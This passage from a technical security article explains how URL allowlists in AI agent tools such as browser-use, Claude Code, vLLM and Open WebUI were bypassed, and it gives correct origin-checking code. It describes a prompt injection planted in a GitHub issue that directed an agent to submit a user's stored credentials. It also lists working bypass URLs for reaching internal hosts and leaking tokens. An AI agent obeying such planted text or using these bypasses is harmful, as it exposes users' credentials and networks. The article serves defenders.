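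Python's widely used `requests` library also accepts userinfo. In the source code that Supermodel Tools reproduces, the library takes the login from the URL if the calling program hasn't supplied one.

browser-use was fully exposed, then, because it opened pages by navigation. Apify's documentation tool was in a better position, at least on paper. It called `fetch(url)` in Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, and a `fetch()` that follows the standard would have refused the userinfo form. The advisory is cautious on this point and states only that Node.js "may follow" such an address. The longer-domain form needed no such luck.

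A later flaw in the same server is a reason not to rely on the client. PT Security's *PT-2026-55219 · Npm · @Apify/Actors-Mcp-Server* (2026) describes how version 0.10.7 built certain addresses by appending a path to a trusted base address. The path was chosen by the publisher of the Actor, Apify's term for a program on its platform. If the publisher set the path to `@attacker.example/mcp`, the result was `https://real-actor-id.apify.actor@attacker.example/mcp`. The trusted host became a username in that URL, so the server sent the request, with the user's Apify token attached, to `attacker.example`.

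In the advisory's test, run in a container with Node.js 24, the token reached the testers' own server. Under the standard, a plain `fetch()` call with that address should have failed, and the advisory doesn't explain how the request got through. NVD's *CVE-2026-50143 Detail* (2026) lists 0.10.11 as the fixed version. A checker that refuses every URL containing userinfo, as the IETF advises for addresses from untrusted sources, doesn't depend on how the client handles those URLs.

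### What an attacker gains

The attacker first has to get the agent to request the disguised URL, usually by planting instructions or a link in something the agent reads. The consequences depend on what the allowlist was protecting.

Claude Code skipped the approval prompt for trusted domains, so when a disguised URL passed the check, the agent made the request automatically. Even a user who carefully approved each new site would not have seen a prompt. The request can also send a secret to the attacker, because disguising the host leaves the path and query free to carry data.

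In Apify's documentation tool, the attacker's main gain was control over the text returned to the model. A model has some reason to follow instructions in a tool's official documentation, and the user has less reason to check them. The advisory also lists account compromise, suggesting that injected text could tell the model to use a particular Apify token in later calls, which would charge work to a victim's account or open the victim's private Actors. This is hard to follow, since an attacker who can write the victim's token into a web page already has it. An attacker could more plausibly supply their own token, so that the agent's work, and any private data in it, ended up in the attacker's account.

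The browser-use bypass also reached hosts inside the user's network. An attacker needs their own domain for the longer-domain form, but with userinfo they can name any host directly, including `localhost` or a company server behind a firewall. This is server-side request forgery, and the agent can read the page as well as request it.

Mudryi and colleagues also showed how a web page could take control of browser-use. They wrote a GitHub issue containing instructions to abandon the current task, visit the researchers' site and submit the user's stored credentials, then had an agent using GPT-4o read it. browser-use keeps real passwords out of the prompt by giving the model placeholders, then substitutes the real values when the model acts. The software can therefore type a password into the attacker's page even though the model never sees it.

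The code for that demonstration set no `allowed_domains`, so it didn't need the URL bypass. Mudryi and colleagues argue that the two flaws together could let an attacker take full control of the agent, but they demonstrated each flaw separately. Their argument is still convincing, because a correct allowlist would have blocked the visit to their site, and the bypass gets around that block.

### Why the severity scores differ

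Organisations have given two of these three flaws different severity scores under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. GitHub's advisory for the browser-use flaw, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-x39x-9qw5-ghrf* (2025), gives 9.3. MITRE, which assigned the flaw its CVE number, gave it 4.0, according to Enginsight's *CVE-2025-47241*. The Spanish cybersecurity agency INCIBE also lists 4.0 in its *CVE-2025-47241* (2025). For the Claude Code flaw, the score is 7.1 from GitHub, 6.5 in GitLab's *CVE-2026-24052* (2026) and 7.4 in *CVE-2026-24052* from the Croatian response team CERT.hr.

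| Flaw | Score | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| browser-use, CVE-2025-47241 | 9.3, critical | GitHub's advisory, in OSV; also Mudryi and colleagues |
| browser-use, CVE-2025-47241 | 4.0, medium | MITRE's rating, in Enginsight; also INCIBE |
| Claude Code, CVE-2026-24052 | 7.1, high (CVSS 4.0) | GitHub's rating, in NVD |
| Claude Code, CVE-2026-24052 | 6.5, medium (CVSS 3.1) | GitLab |
| Claude Code, CVE-2026-24052 | 7.4 | CERT.hr |
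| Apify, CVE-2026-46341 | 6.1, medium | OSV and Corgea |

The two browser-use scores use the same version of the scoring system, so they differ because GitHub and MITRE judged the flaw differently. GitHub rated the attack as easy, with a high loss of confidentiality, while MITRE rated it as difficult, with no loss of confidentiality and a small effect on data integrity. MITRE's confidentiality rating is hard to defend because the flaw lets an agent read internal services. Its difficulty rating is easier to defend, since the attacker first has to get the agent to open the URL. Both ratings assume that no user has to do anything, which is true of an unattended agent but not always of one that waits for a user to give it a task.

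The gaps for Claude Code are smaller, and GitHub used a newer version of the scoring system than GitLab, so their scores aren't directly comparable. None of these numbers reflects what a particular agent can reach. The same bypass is far more dangerous on a machine with credentials and access to a company network than in an empty container.

The databases also file these closely related mistakes under different kinds of weakness. Claude Code's flaw is listed as an open redirect, although the advisory describes no redirect. Apify's is listed under permissive lists of allowed inputs and improper input validation, and browser-use's under non-canonical URL paths, although the error was in the authority. Searching for "allowlist bypass" or `startsWith` will turn up more earlier cases to test a checker against than searching by category.

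## Comparing parsed origins, step by step

A correct checker doesn't search the URL for an approved name. It parses the URL, takes the scheme, host and port from the result, and tests whether all three equal those of one entry on the list. The steps are:

1. Parse the text as an absolute URL. Refuse it if parsing fails.
2. Require `https`, or `http` where the list has an `http` entry for that host and port.
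3. Refuse any URL that contains userinfo.
4. Read the host and port from the parsed result, and fill in the default port if there is none.
5. Compare the scheme, host and port with each entry. The program should have parsed the entries in the same way when it loaded the list.
6. Send the request from the parsed URL, not from the original text.
7. Refuse the request if any step causes an error.

In the first step, "absolute" means that the URL includes a scheme and host. Links on web pages are often relative, such as `/guides/setup`, so the program has to combine them with the page's address before checking them. Checking first is unsafe because text that looks like a path can replace the host. Combined with `https://docs.example.com/`, the link `//attacker.example/x` becomes `https://attacker.example/x`. The documentation for Python's standard URL parser, *urllib.parse*, warns that joining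 a trusted address to text from an attacker is generally not secure for this reason.

The third step, refusing userinfo, prevents harm from logins in links to approved sites. The comparison already rejects a URL that uses an approved name only as a username, because the parser returns the attacker's host. But suppose an attacker has an account on `api.example.com` and plants a link containing its username and password. If the client sends that login, the agent will work in the attacker's account, where the attacker could later read whatever the agent stored. Refusing userinfo has almost no downside, since WHATWG provides no valid way to write a login in a URL. Its parser still accepts one, noting an error and continuing, so the checker has to look for userinfo itself.

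The sixth step matters because parsers silently alter the URLs they read. WHATWG's procedure removes tabs and line breaks anywhere in the text, and spaces at either end. Python has removed tabs and line breaks since version 3.10 and leading spaces since version 3.12. If the program checks the cleaned-up URL but sends the original, the client interprets text that the checker never examined. The browser-use flaw arose in a similar way, because the checker and the browser determined the host separately.

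### In JavaScript

JavaScript's built-in `URL` class follows WHATWG's procedure and has an `origin` property, which keeps the code short:

```js
function parseWebUrl(text) {
  const u = new URL(text);                 // throws if parsing fails
  if (u.protocol !== "https:" && u.protocol !== "http:")
    throw new Error("only http and https URLs are allowed");
  if (u.username || u.password)
    throw new Error("the URL contains a login");
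  return u;
}

function loadEntry(text) {
  const u = parseWebUrl(text);
  if (u.href !== u.origin + "/")
    throw new Error("not a bare origin: " + text);
  return u.origin;
}

const allowed = new Set([
  "https://docs.example.com",
  "https://api.example.com:8443",
].map((entry) => loadEntry(entry)));

function approve(text) {
  const u = parseWebUrl(text);
  if (!allowed.has(u.origin))
    throw new Error(u.origin + " is not on the allowlist");
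  return u.href;
}

const response = await fetch(approve(requested), { redirect: "error" });
```

The `origin` property joins the scheme, host and port into one string, omitting the port if it is the default, so comparing two of these strings compares all three parts. `parseWebUrl` accepts both `http` and `https` URLs, but an `http` URL will match only if the allowlist contains an `http` entry.

`href` is the whole URL in WHATWG's standard spelling. `loadEntry` checks it to reject entries that contain more than an origin. Without this check, a developer who listed `https://docs.example.com/guides/` might expect to approve only the guides, but the program would discard the path and approve the whole site.

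The program calls `approve` inside the call to `fetch`, so an exception prevents the request. Code that catches the exception must still refuse the request. A newer function, `URL.parse(text)`, returns `null` on failure instead of throwing, so code that uses it has to test for `null`. The `redirect` option stops the client from following a redirect to an unchecked address.

Programs can also build addresses by setting properties of a parsed `URL` object. Apify's server sent a user's token to the wrong host because it appended `@attacker.example/mcp` to a trusted address as text. Assigning the same string to the object's `pathname` property would have kept the host unchanged and produced `https://real-actor-id.apify.actor/@attacker.example/mcp`, because under WHATWG's rules, setting that property can change only the path.

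### In Python

Python's standard parser has no `origin` property, so the program has to assemble the three parts:

```python
from urllib.parse import urlsplit, urlunsplit

DEFAULT_PORTS = {"https": 443, "http": 80}

def parse_web_url(text):
    parts = urlsplit(text)
    if parts.scheme not in DEFAULT_PORTS:
        raise ValueError("only http and https URLs are allowed")
    if parts.username is not None:
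        raise ValueError("the URL contains a login")
    if not parts.hostname:
        raise ValueError("the URL has no host")
    port = parts.port                      # raises ValueError if invalid
    if port is None:
        port = DEFAULT_PORTS[parts.scheme]
    return parts, (parts.scheme, parts.hostname, port)

def load_entry(text):
    parts, origin = parse_web_url(text)
    if parts.path not in ("", "/") or parts.query or parts.fragment:
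        raise ValueError("not a bare origin: " + text)
    return origin, parts.netloc

ALLOWED = dict(load_entry(entry) for entry in [
    "https://docs.example.com",
    "https://api.example.com:8443",
])

def approve(text):
    parts, origin = parse_web_url(text)
    if origin not in ALLOWED:
        raise ValueError(f"{origin} is not on the allowlist")
    return urlunsplit((parts.scheme, ALLOWED[origin],
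                       parts.path or "/", parts.query, ""))
```

The program then passes the result of `approve(url)` to its HTTP client, with redirects turned off.

This version needs more tests than the JavaScript one because `urlsplit` rarely raises an error. According to Python's documentation, the function doesn't validate its input and may return empty strings where another parser would report an error. For example, it parses `www.cwi.nl/%7Eguido/Python.html` as a path with no scheme or host. An invalid port causes an error only when the program reads the `port` attribute, so a checker that never reads it will accept `https://docs.example.com:7z/`.

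Setting the default port with the shorter `port = parts.port or 443` would treat port 0 as missing, because Python counts zero as false. The checker would then approve a URL for port 0 as if it were for port 443.

The `geturl()` method in Python's parser reassembles the parts of a URL, but it copies the authority as the attacker wrote it. The code above takes the authority from the approved entry instead. The developer therefore wrote everything in the outgoing URL up to the first slash after the host, except the scheme, which the checker has already matched. This is useful in Python because its parser, according to its documentation, complies with neither of the two URL specifications, and the HTTP client may use a different parser.

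The documentation also advises programmers to verify each part before trusting it, for instance by checking the host name for anything strange. An allowlist check largely does this already, since a strange name won't equal an approved one.

### What normalisation changes

Normalisation means turning equivalent spellings of a URL into one standard spelling before comparing them. The two parsers do different amounts of it. With `https://docs.example.com` on the list, the code above gives these results:

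| Requested URL | JavaScript | Python |
|---|---|---|
| `https://DOCS.Example.com/` | Allowed: the parser lower-cases the host | Allowed, for the same reason |
| `https://docs.example.com:443/` | Allowed: the parser drops the default port | Allowed: the code fills in 443 where the port is missing |
| `https://docs%2Eexample.com/` | Allowed: the parser decodes `%2E` to a dot | Refused: the parser leaves `%2E` as it is |
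| `https://docs.example.com./` | Refused: the final dot makes it a different host | Refused, for the same reason |

The third URL uses percent-encoding, which writes a character as a percent sign and two hexadecimal digits. Python rejects the URL, which is unlikely to inconvenience anyone because few legitimate links percent-encode the host. JavaScript accepts it, and this is safe because the client receives `href`, which contains the decoded host.

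Decoding a URL before parsing it can change which host the parser finds. WHATWG's parser first finds where the host ends, then decodes the host and fails if the result contains a forbidden character, such as a slash. It therefore rejects `https://docs.example.com%2F.attacker.example/`. A checker that decoded the whole URL first would get `https://docs.example.com/.attacker.example/` and approve it. If the program then passed the original URL to a client that left `%2F` undecoded, the client might look up a name under `attacker.example`. A reviewer should look for any decoding that happens before parsing.

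A trailing dot marks a DNS name as complete, so `docs.example.com.` normally leads to the same server as `docs.example.com`. WHATWG's HTML standard treats them as different hosts, with different origins. Extra code to strip the dot would be hard to justify, since such links are rare and refusing them does no damage. Some developers will still want to strip it, particularly because certificate checks ignore it.

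A trailing dot matters more for a blocklist than for an allowlist, because a blocklist entry for `attacker.example` would miss `attacker.example.` and let the request through. Numeric addresses are an exception, because the WHATWG parser removes the final dot from `127.0.0.1.` before the comparison.

JavaScript also converts names with non-English letters to the ASCII form that DNS uses, so `faß.example` becomes `xn--fa-hia.example`. Python's parser doesn't, so a Python checker with the `xn--` form on its list will refuse a link that uses the original letters.

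### Two traps in JavaScript's origin property

Both traps involve schemes other than `http` and `https`, and they are the reason `parseWebUrl` checks the scheme before anything reads `origin`.

The first concerns URLs with no usable origin, such as `data:` URLs. WHATWG calls their origins opaque. The `origin` property returns the string `"null"` for every opaque origin, so two unrelated URLs can appear to have the same origin.

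A small mistake in the list can turn this into a bypass. Suppose a developer adds `docs.example.com:8443` and forgets `https://`. Because schemes can contain dots, the parser treats `docs.example.com` as the scheme, reports no error, and gives the entry the origin `"null"`. A checker that compares only `origin` strings will then approve every `data:` URL, whose entire content an attacker can write. In software that gives `file:` URLs an opaque origin, it will approve those too, which could let a browser agent open files on the user's machine. The same entry without a port, `docs.example.com`, does cause an error, so a developer who tested only that form would not notice the problem.

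An allowlist checker can compare origins as strings if it first limits the scheme to `http` and `https`. Every origin it compares then consists of a scheme, host and port, and West points out that the string form of such an origin loses no information. A comment in Google's URL library warns that the string form is never safe for security checks because of `"null"`, but an allowlist doesn't need a rule that strict.

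The second trap is the `blob:` URL, which refers to data that a program already holds in memory. Its `origin` property returns the origin of the page that created it, which is embedded in the URL. For `blob:https://docs.example.com/1234`, it returns `https://docs.example.com`, although opening the URL contacts no server. An attacker would usually gain little, because the client finds nothing unless a page has stored data under that exact address. But the checker would still have approved a URL that sends no request to the listed site, and the data could have come from anywhere.

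Browser makers have begun to add an `Origin` object that compares origins without converting them to strings. Chrome's developers approved it in December 2025 for version 144, according to Chromestatus's *Intent to Ship* (2025). WebKit, the engine in Safari, turned it on by default in January 2026, as van Kesteren's *Enable the Origin API by default* (2026) records. With this object, the faulty entry above would match nothing instead of matching every opaque origin. The object doesn't replace the other steps, because it still takes a `blob:` URL's origin from the embedded address and ignores userinfo. A checker that runs outside a browser may not have it.

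### Six URLs worked through

The allowlist in the code has two entries, which the program loads as (`https`, `docs.example.com`, 443) and (`https`, `api.example.com`, 8443).

| Requested URL | Scheme, host, port | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| `HTTPS://Docs.Example.com:443/guides?lang=en` | `https`, `docs.example.com`, 443 | Allowed |
| `https://api.example.com:8443/v1/search` | `https`, `api.example.com`, 8443 | Allowed |
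| `https://docs.example.com:8443/guides` | `https`, `docs.example.com`, 8443 | Refused: no entry has this host with this port |
| `http://docs.example.com/guides` | `http`, `docs.example.com`, 80 | Refused: the scheme and port differ |
| `https://docs.example.com:8443@attacker.example/` | `https`, `attacker.example`, 443 | Refused: the URL contains a login |
| `https://docs.example.com./guides` | `https`, `docs.example.com.`, 443 | Refused: the host has a final dot |

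The third URL combines the host of one entry with the port of the other. A checker that kept approved hosts and approved ports in separate lists would accept it.

The fifth URL has the same form as the one that got past browser-use. The checker refuses it at the third step. Without that step, the comparison would still refuse it, because `attacker.example` is in neither entry.

### When comparing text is safe

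Comparing URLs as text is safe when the match must be exact, and one security standard requires exact matching. The checker accepts a requested URL only if it is identical, character for character, to an address that a developer has approved. It doesn't have to identify the host, and it refuses any URL that differs from the approved text, including a disguised one.

The standard concerns OAuth, a protocol that lets a user give one application access to an account on another service. After the user agrees, the service sends the user's browser back to the application with a secret code in the URL. An attacker who could change the return address would receive the code, so applications register their return addresses in advance. Some services let applications register patterns, such as `https://*.somesite.example/*` for any subdomain. These patterns can admit an attacker's site, just as a loose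 regular expression can.

In *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (RFC 9700), Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues report several successful attacks on pattern matching. They conclude that pattern matching is harder to implement and manage than exact matching, and require services to compare the full strings. The only exception is the port in a `localhost` address, which may differ for applications installed on the user's device.

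Exact matching suits OAuth because the application registers an address and later sends the same string. It also suits an agent tool that requests a few fixed addresses, such as a status page or a release feed. It is stricter than an origin check because it also fixes the path and query, so the URL can't carry stolen data. It doesn't suit an agent that browses documentation, because the developer would have to list every page and search query.

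A prefix that ends in a slash, such as `https://docs.example.com/`, also fixes the host. It is enough for a small list that one careful person maintains, if the agent needs the whole site. A longer prefix that includes a path still fixes the host but doesn't reliably confine requests to that path.

Both methods reject some harmless URLs. Textuality's *How to Compare Uniform Resource Identifiers* calls these errors false negatives, meaning that two spellings of one address appear different. It notes that more processing makes them rarer but no method can eliminate them. The table compares an exact match for `https://docs.example.com/start`, a prefix match for `https://docs.example.com/` and the origin check.

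| Requested URL | Exact match | Prefix with slash | Origin check |
|---|---|---|---|
| `https://docs.example.com/start` | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| `https://docs.example.com/start#install` | Refused | Allowed | Allowed |
| `https://docs.example.com/search?q=tls` | Refused | Allowed | Allowed |
| `https://docs.example.com:443/start` | Refused | Refused | Allowed |
| `https://Docs.example.com/start` | Refused | Refused | Allowed |
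| `https://docs.example.com?lang=en` | Refused | Refused | Allowed |

These refusals are safe, but a developer who sees `https://docs.example.com?lang=en` fail may delete the trailing slash from the allowlist entry to make it work. The checker will then also admit `https://docs.example.com.attacker.example/`, and tests that use only approved addresses will not reveal the problem.

Running the prefix test on the parsed URL removes most of these false refusals. In JavaScript, `new URL(text).href.startsWith("https://docs.example.com/")` accepts the last five URLs in the table. It also avoids both traps in the `origin` property, because `href` keeps the real scheme at the front. It refuses a URL with a login. The test still depends on the final slash in the prefix, so comparing origins is the better default for a list that several people will edit.

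## Malformed URLs and parsers that disagree about the host

A checker can extract a host correctly by its own rules and still approve a request to the wrong machine. This happens when the HTTP client parses the same URL by different rules and finds a different host, a problem called parser disagreement. To cause it, an attacker needs a malformed URL that the two programs repair in different ways.

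### Open WebUI: one backslash, two hosts

Open WebUI, a self-hosted platform for language models, can fetch web pages. Its developers wrote the `validate_url` function to keep those requests away from the server's own machine and network. The function extracts the host with Python's `urlparse`, looks up its IP addresses and rejects private ones. Open WebUI then passes the original URL to the `requests` library, which opens the connection.

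Corgea's *Open WebUI has a Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF) bypass in `validate_url`* reproduces the advisory for the flaw, CVE-2026-45400, with a URL that passes the check:

`http://127.0.0.1:6666\@1.1.1.1`

The address 127.0.0.1 is the server itself, and 1.1.1.1 is a public address. The two programs divide the text like this:

| Text | `urlparse`, in the checker | `requests`, the client |
|---|---|---|
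| `http:` | Scheme | Scheme |
| `//` | Start of the authority | Start of the authority |
| `127.0.0.1` | Username | Host |
| `:` | Separator between username and password | Separator between host and port |
| `6666` | Password | Port |
| `\` | Last character of the password | End of the authority |
| `@` | End of the userinfo | Part of the path |
| `1.1.1.1` | Host | Part of the path |

The checker therefore examines 1.1.1.1 and approves the request, but the client connects to port 6666 on the server. In the advisory's test, the function refused the same local address when the URL had no backslash. Any public host works as the decoy, and another test URL used `baidu.com`.

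OSV's *CVE-2026-45400* (2026) gives a severity of 8.5 and lists 0.9.5 as the fixed version. According to Snyk's *Server-side Request Forgery (SSRF) Affecting open-webui package* (2026), a tab, carriage return or line feed can also make the two libraries disagree.

### The rule behind each reading

In RFC 3986's grammar, a slash, question mark or number sign ends the authority, but a backslash doesn't, so the whole of `127.0.0.1:6666\@1.1.1.1` is the authority. The @ sign separates the userinfo from the host, so the host is 1.1.1.1.

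But RFC 3986's grammar doesn't allow a backslash in userinfo, so the URL is invalid. A parser that enforced the grammar would reject it. Python's parser doesn't validate its input, so it splits the URL anyway.

The WHATWG URL standard treats a backslash as a slash in `http` and `https` URLs, because browsers do. Its parser reads `127.0.0.1:6666` and then reaches the backslash, which ends the authority. The parser records an `invalid-reverse-solidus` validation error and continues. The normalized URL is `http://127.0.0.1:6666/@1.1.1.1`.

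The `requests` library finds the same host as WHATWG's procedure but a different path. It uses urllib3's parser, and Kallus and Smith (2023) found in *dippy_gram* that this parser keeps the backslash in the path as `%5C`. So urllib3 follows neither specification exactly, and a developer can't predict its behaviour from the one it aims to follow.

The disagreement also works in the other direction. Suppose a JavaScript checker approves `docs.example.com`, and an attacker supplies `https://docs.example.com\@attacker.example/`. The `URL` class treats the backslash as a slash, so it returns the approved host and puts the @ sign in the path, where a test for userinfo misses it. If the program then gives the original text to a client that reads the backslash as Python does, the request goes to `attacker.example`. Sending the parsed URL's `href` prevents this, because it contains a real slash after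 the approved host.

The Python checker in the previous section refuses both forms, since `urlparse` and its sibling `urlsplit` see a login in each.

### vLLM: a fix that reversed the problem

The trick that bypassed Open WebUI's block on private addresses also defeats an allowlist. vLLM, a program that runs language models and answers requests to them, lets users include the URL of an image or other media in a request. An operator can restrict those URLs with a list called `allowed_media_domains`. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2020* shows that vLLM checked the host with `urlparse` and fetched the file with `requests`, the same pair as in Open WebUI. OSV's *CVE-2026-24779* (2026), published in January 2026, describes the same flaw.

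The developers changed the checker to use urllib3's parser, which matches `requests`. But vLLM has a second method for fetching media, `load_from_url_async`. As OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3411* explains, that method uses the aiohttp library, which has a different parser, yarl. The allowlist again had a bypass, now with the hosts in the opposite order:

| Checker | Client | URL that passes | Host contacted |
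|---|---|---|---|
| `urlparse` | `requests` | `http://internal.example\@allowed.example/` | `internal.example` |
| urllib3 | aiohttp | `http://allowed.example\@internal.example/` | `internal.example` |

vuln.today's *CVE-2026-25960* (2026) calls the second flaw a regression and reports no public exploitation. In Kallus and Smith's tests, `urlparse` and yarl had read the backslash in the same way. The fix may therefore have created a disagreement that the asynchronous method didn't have before. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-25960 Detail*, it affected the fix in version 0.15.1, and the developers corrected it in 0.17.0.

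### Other malformed forms

The table shows how WHATWG's parser handles other malformed URLs, and how a different program may read them. `⟨tab⟩` represents an actual tab character.

| Requested URL | WHATWG's host | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| `https://docs.exa⟨tab⟩mple.com/` | `docs.example.com` | The tab stays in the host, raw or as `%09` |
| `https:attacker.example/` | `attacker.example` | No host; the name is a path |
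| `https:////attacker.example/` | `attacker.example` | An empty host, followed by a path |
| `https://x@docs.example.com@attacker.example/` | `attacker.example` | The host starts after the first @ sign |
| `https://%61ttacker.example/` | `attacker.example` | The host contains a literal `%61` |
| `https://docs.example.com:443:8443/` | None; parsing fails | One of the two ports, depending on the parser |

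**Tabs and line breaks.** A filter that searches the raw text for `attacker.example` will miss the name if there is a tab inside it, but WHATWG's parser deletes the tab and finds the host. In *yoU aRe a Liar*, Ajmani, Koishybayev and Kapravelos put a carriage return and line feed inside 127.0.0.1. Python's parser removed them, urllib3 encoded them, PHP replaced them with an underscore, curl reported an error, and other parsers kept them.

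Without a base URL, WHATWG's parser accepts any number of slashes after `https:`, including none, so it parses `https:attacker.example/x` as `https://attacker.example/x`. If there is a base URL with the same scheme, the parser treats that text as a relative link. On a page at `https://docs.example.com/`, it resolves to `https://docs.example.com/attacker.example/x`.

One parser can therefore return two different hosts for the same link. It returns the approved host when a program resolves the link against the page's address for the check, but returns `attacker.example` if the program then sends the original text without that address.

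Backslashes in relative links can also make parsers disagree about the host. Under WHATWG's rules, the link `/\attacker.example/x` on an `https` page leads to `https://attacker.example/x`, because `/\` counts as `//`. A program following RFC 3986 recognizes only the first slash and treats everything after it as part of a path on the original host.

When a URL's authority contains several @ signs, WHATWG's parser treats the last one as the separator between the userinfo (the login details) and the host, and encodes the earlier ones as `%40`. RFC 3986's grammar allows only one unencoded @ sign there, so a URL with more than one is invalid. *URL Interop* (daniel.haxx.se), a comparison of the two specifications, interprets the RFC as making the first @ sign the separator. Given `https://user@docs.example.com@attacker.example/`, a parser that splits at the first @ sign and discards everything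 from the second could return `docs.example.com`, while WHATWG's parser returns `attacker.example`. A checker can avoid this ambiguity by rejecting every URL that contains userinfo.

WHATWG's parser decodes percent-encoding in the host before it checks for numeric addresses, so `http://%31%32%37.0.0.1/` leads to 127.0.0.1. A parser that leaves the encoding in place treats the host as a name instead of a local address. RFC 3986 permits percent-encoding in a host but requires programs that produce URLs to use it only for UTF-8 text.

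Kallus and Smith found that Python's standard parser and two others read the port in `http://example.com: +8_0` as 80. All three used Python's `int` function, which ignores surrounding spaces and accepts a plus sign and underscores between digits. A disagreement about such a port doesn't affect the checker in the previous section, because it copies the authority from the approved entry.

### Many spellings of one IPv4 address

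An IPv4 address is a 32-bit number. People usually write it as four decimal numbers, one for each byte, but many programs accept other forms. text/plain's *Guidelines for URL Storage and Comparison* (2026) warns that attackers can use them to evade matching rules. Cloud servers commonly offer credentials and configuration data at 169.254.169.254, so this address is a frequent target:

| Form | Spelling |
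|---|---|
| Four decimal parts | `169.254.169.254` |
| Short | `169.254.43518` |
| Single decimal number | `2852039166` |
| Octal | `0251.0376.0251.0376` |
| Hexadecimal | `0xa9fea9fe` |

To convert the single number by hand, divide by 256 repeatedly and keep the remainders:

1. 2,852,039,166 ÷ 256 = 11,140,777, remainder 254.
2. 11,140,777 ÷ 256 = 43,518, remainder 169.
3. 43,518 ÷ 256 = 169, remainder 254.
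4. 169 is less than 256, so it is the first byte.

Reading the results from last to first gives 169.254.169.254. The short form joins the last two bytes into one number, 169 × 256 + 254 = 43,518. In the hexadecimal form, each pair of digits is a byte, with `a9` for 169 and `fe` for 254.

WHATWG's parser converts all of these spellings to four decimal parts. RFC 3986 recognises only that form as an IPv4 address, so a parser that follows it treats `2852039166` as a name. But according to daniel.haxx.se, the operating system's lookup function often accepts the other forms and converts that name to the IPv4 address.

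Leading zeros are especially risky because they look harmless. WHATWG's parser reads the `012` in `012.0.0.1` as octal and gets 10.0.0.1, a private address. A checker that ignores the zero gets 12.0.0.1, which is public, and lets the request through.

Hosts without a dot caused trouble in Internet Explorer in the early 2000s. According to text/plain, some Windows code assumed these hosts were on the local intranet and trusted them more, but a public address written as a single number has no dot either.

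These spellings are mainly a problem for blocklists. Open WebUI's default list includes 169.254.169.254, but in the advisory's copy of the code, the filter only tests whether the URL ends with that text. It misses every alternative spelling and `http://169.254.169.254/latest/`, so a separate test for private addresses has to catch these URLs. An origin allowlist rejects an unlisted address however it is spelled. If the developer has approved an IP address, WHATWG's conversion may let other spellings of it match, but they lead to the same machine.

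### auth-fetch-mcp: the parser changed the spelling

Normalisation can itself cause a bypass if the next check is written for a different spelling. auth-fetch-mcp is an MCP server that lets AI assistants read pages that require a login. Its `assertSafeUrl()` function blocks private addresses and loopback addresses, which lead back to the same machine. OSV's *CVE-2026-49857* (2026) describes how an attacker could get past it with an IPv4-mapped IPv6 address, which is an IPv4 address written in the longer IPv6 format.

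For example, `::ffff:127.0.0.1` contains 127.0.0.1. The developers had anticipated this form. According to SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-49857*, their code removed `::ffff:` and tested whether the rest was an IPv4 address. With `http://[::ffff:127.0.0.1]:31337/`, the program did the following:

1. Node.js parsed the URL by WHATWG's rules, which write every part of an IPv6 address in hexadecimal. The bytes 127, 0, 0 and 1 are `7f`, `00`, `00` and `01`, so the host became `[::ffff:7f00:1]`.
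2. The code removed the prefix, leaving `7f00:1`.
3. Node's `net.isIPv4('7f00:1')` returned false because the text wasn't in the dotted form.
4. The code concluded that the address wasn't private and approved the request.

WHATWG's parser never outputs the dotted form inside an IPv6 address, so the developers' precaution could not work for an address in a URL. A unit test that called the function directly with `::ffff:127.0.0.1` would still have passed. Test output in Strobes' *CVE-2026-49857* shows that the function blocked 127.0.0.1 and `[::1]`, the ordinary IPv6 loopback address, but a request using the IPv4-mapped form reached an internal service.

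The OSV record is inconsistent about the fix. Its description puts both the faulty check and the patch in version 3.0.1, but its structured data lists 3.0.2 as a fixed version, so users should install 3.0.2 or later.

Open WebUI had a related flaw, CVE-2026-45331. Tenable's *CVE-2026-45331* (2026) explains that the code used a validation library to check whether an IPv6 address was private, but with an option the library didn't support. The resulting error evaluated as false, so every IPv6 address passed. The fix proposed in Corgea's *Open WebUI has a full SSRF Vulnerability in the RAG Web Search* reads the address as a number with Python's `ipaddress` module, extracts any IPv4 address inside it and checks that too. This is safer than cutting text because the result doesn't depend on how the address is written.

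### What researchers measured

Orange Tsai demonstrated attacks based on parser disagreement at the Black Hat conference in 2017, and several groups then studied how widespread the disagreement was.

In January 2022, the security firms Claroty and Snyk published a comparison of 16 URL parsers. They identified five sources of confusion: missing or malformed schemes, irregular numbers of slashes, backslashes, percent-encoding, and using a general parser for a scheme with its own rules. They also found eight vulnerabilities in software written in several languages. One was in a function called `make_safe_url`, which an attacker could bypass with `/////evil.com/path`.

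Claroty's main example is a bypass of an allowlist in Log4j, a Java logging library. A flaw discovered in December 2021 let attackers make servers load code from an address in a logged message. The developers responded by restricting the lookups to approved hosts, by default only the local machine. But the restriction accepted this address:

`ldap://127.0.0.1#.evilhost.com:1389/a`

The checker ended the host at the number sign and read the host as 127.0.0.1. On some systems, mainly macOS, the code that made the connection treated the number sign as part of the name and looked up `127.0.0.1#.evilhost.com`, which is under the attacker's domain.

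Ajmani and colleagues, working at about the same time, automated the comparison. They collected 1,445 URLs from the test suites of popular parsers, ran them through eight parsers, and counted 4,262 inconsistencies. One URL could count several times. Of the inconsistencies, 56% affected the scheme, host or port, which together make up an origin. Test suites contain many deliberately strange addresses, so these figures don't show how often ordinary links are ambiguous.

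In *URL location ambiguity*, Reynolds (2022) identified nine differences across more than a dozen parsers. He used them to build "equivocal URLs", which mislead software that classifies malicious links if it parses the URL differently from the user's client. A filter that uses an outside service to check whether a URL is safe has the same weakness.

Kallus and Smith used differential fuzzing, which generates many inputs and looks for ones that make similar programs behave differently. They started with 200 URLs from WebKit's tests and changed, added or removed characters, or swapped parts of the URL. After each run, they compared whether six Python parsers accepted the input and what host and other parts each parser returned. Their reports led to two fixes in Python's own parser and one each in urllib3 and the rfc3986 library. They describe the results as preliminary and had no reliable way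 to count distinct bugs.

Taken together, the results from Ajmani and colleagues and from Kallus and Smith show how parsers divided over the backslash in 2022 and 2023:

| Host found in `http://first.example\@second.example` | Parsers |
|---|---|
| `first.example` | Chrome, whatwg-url and url-parse (JavaScript), urllib3 and rfc3986 (Python) |
| `second.example` | Python's `urllib`, yarl, Hyperlink and furl (Python), PHP, curl, uri-js (JavaScript) |

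A Python program that controls a Chromium browser, such as browser-use, uses parsers from both rows. Replacing browser-use's faulty splitting at the colon with `urlparse(url).hostname` would not be enough if the program still sent the original URL to Chromium and allowed userinfo.

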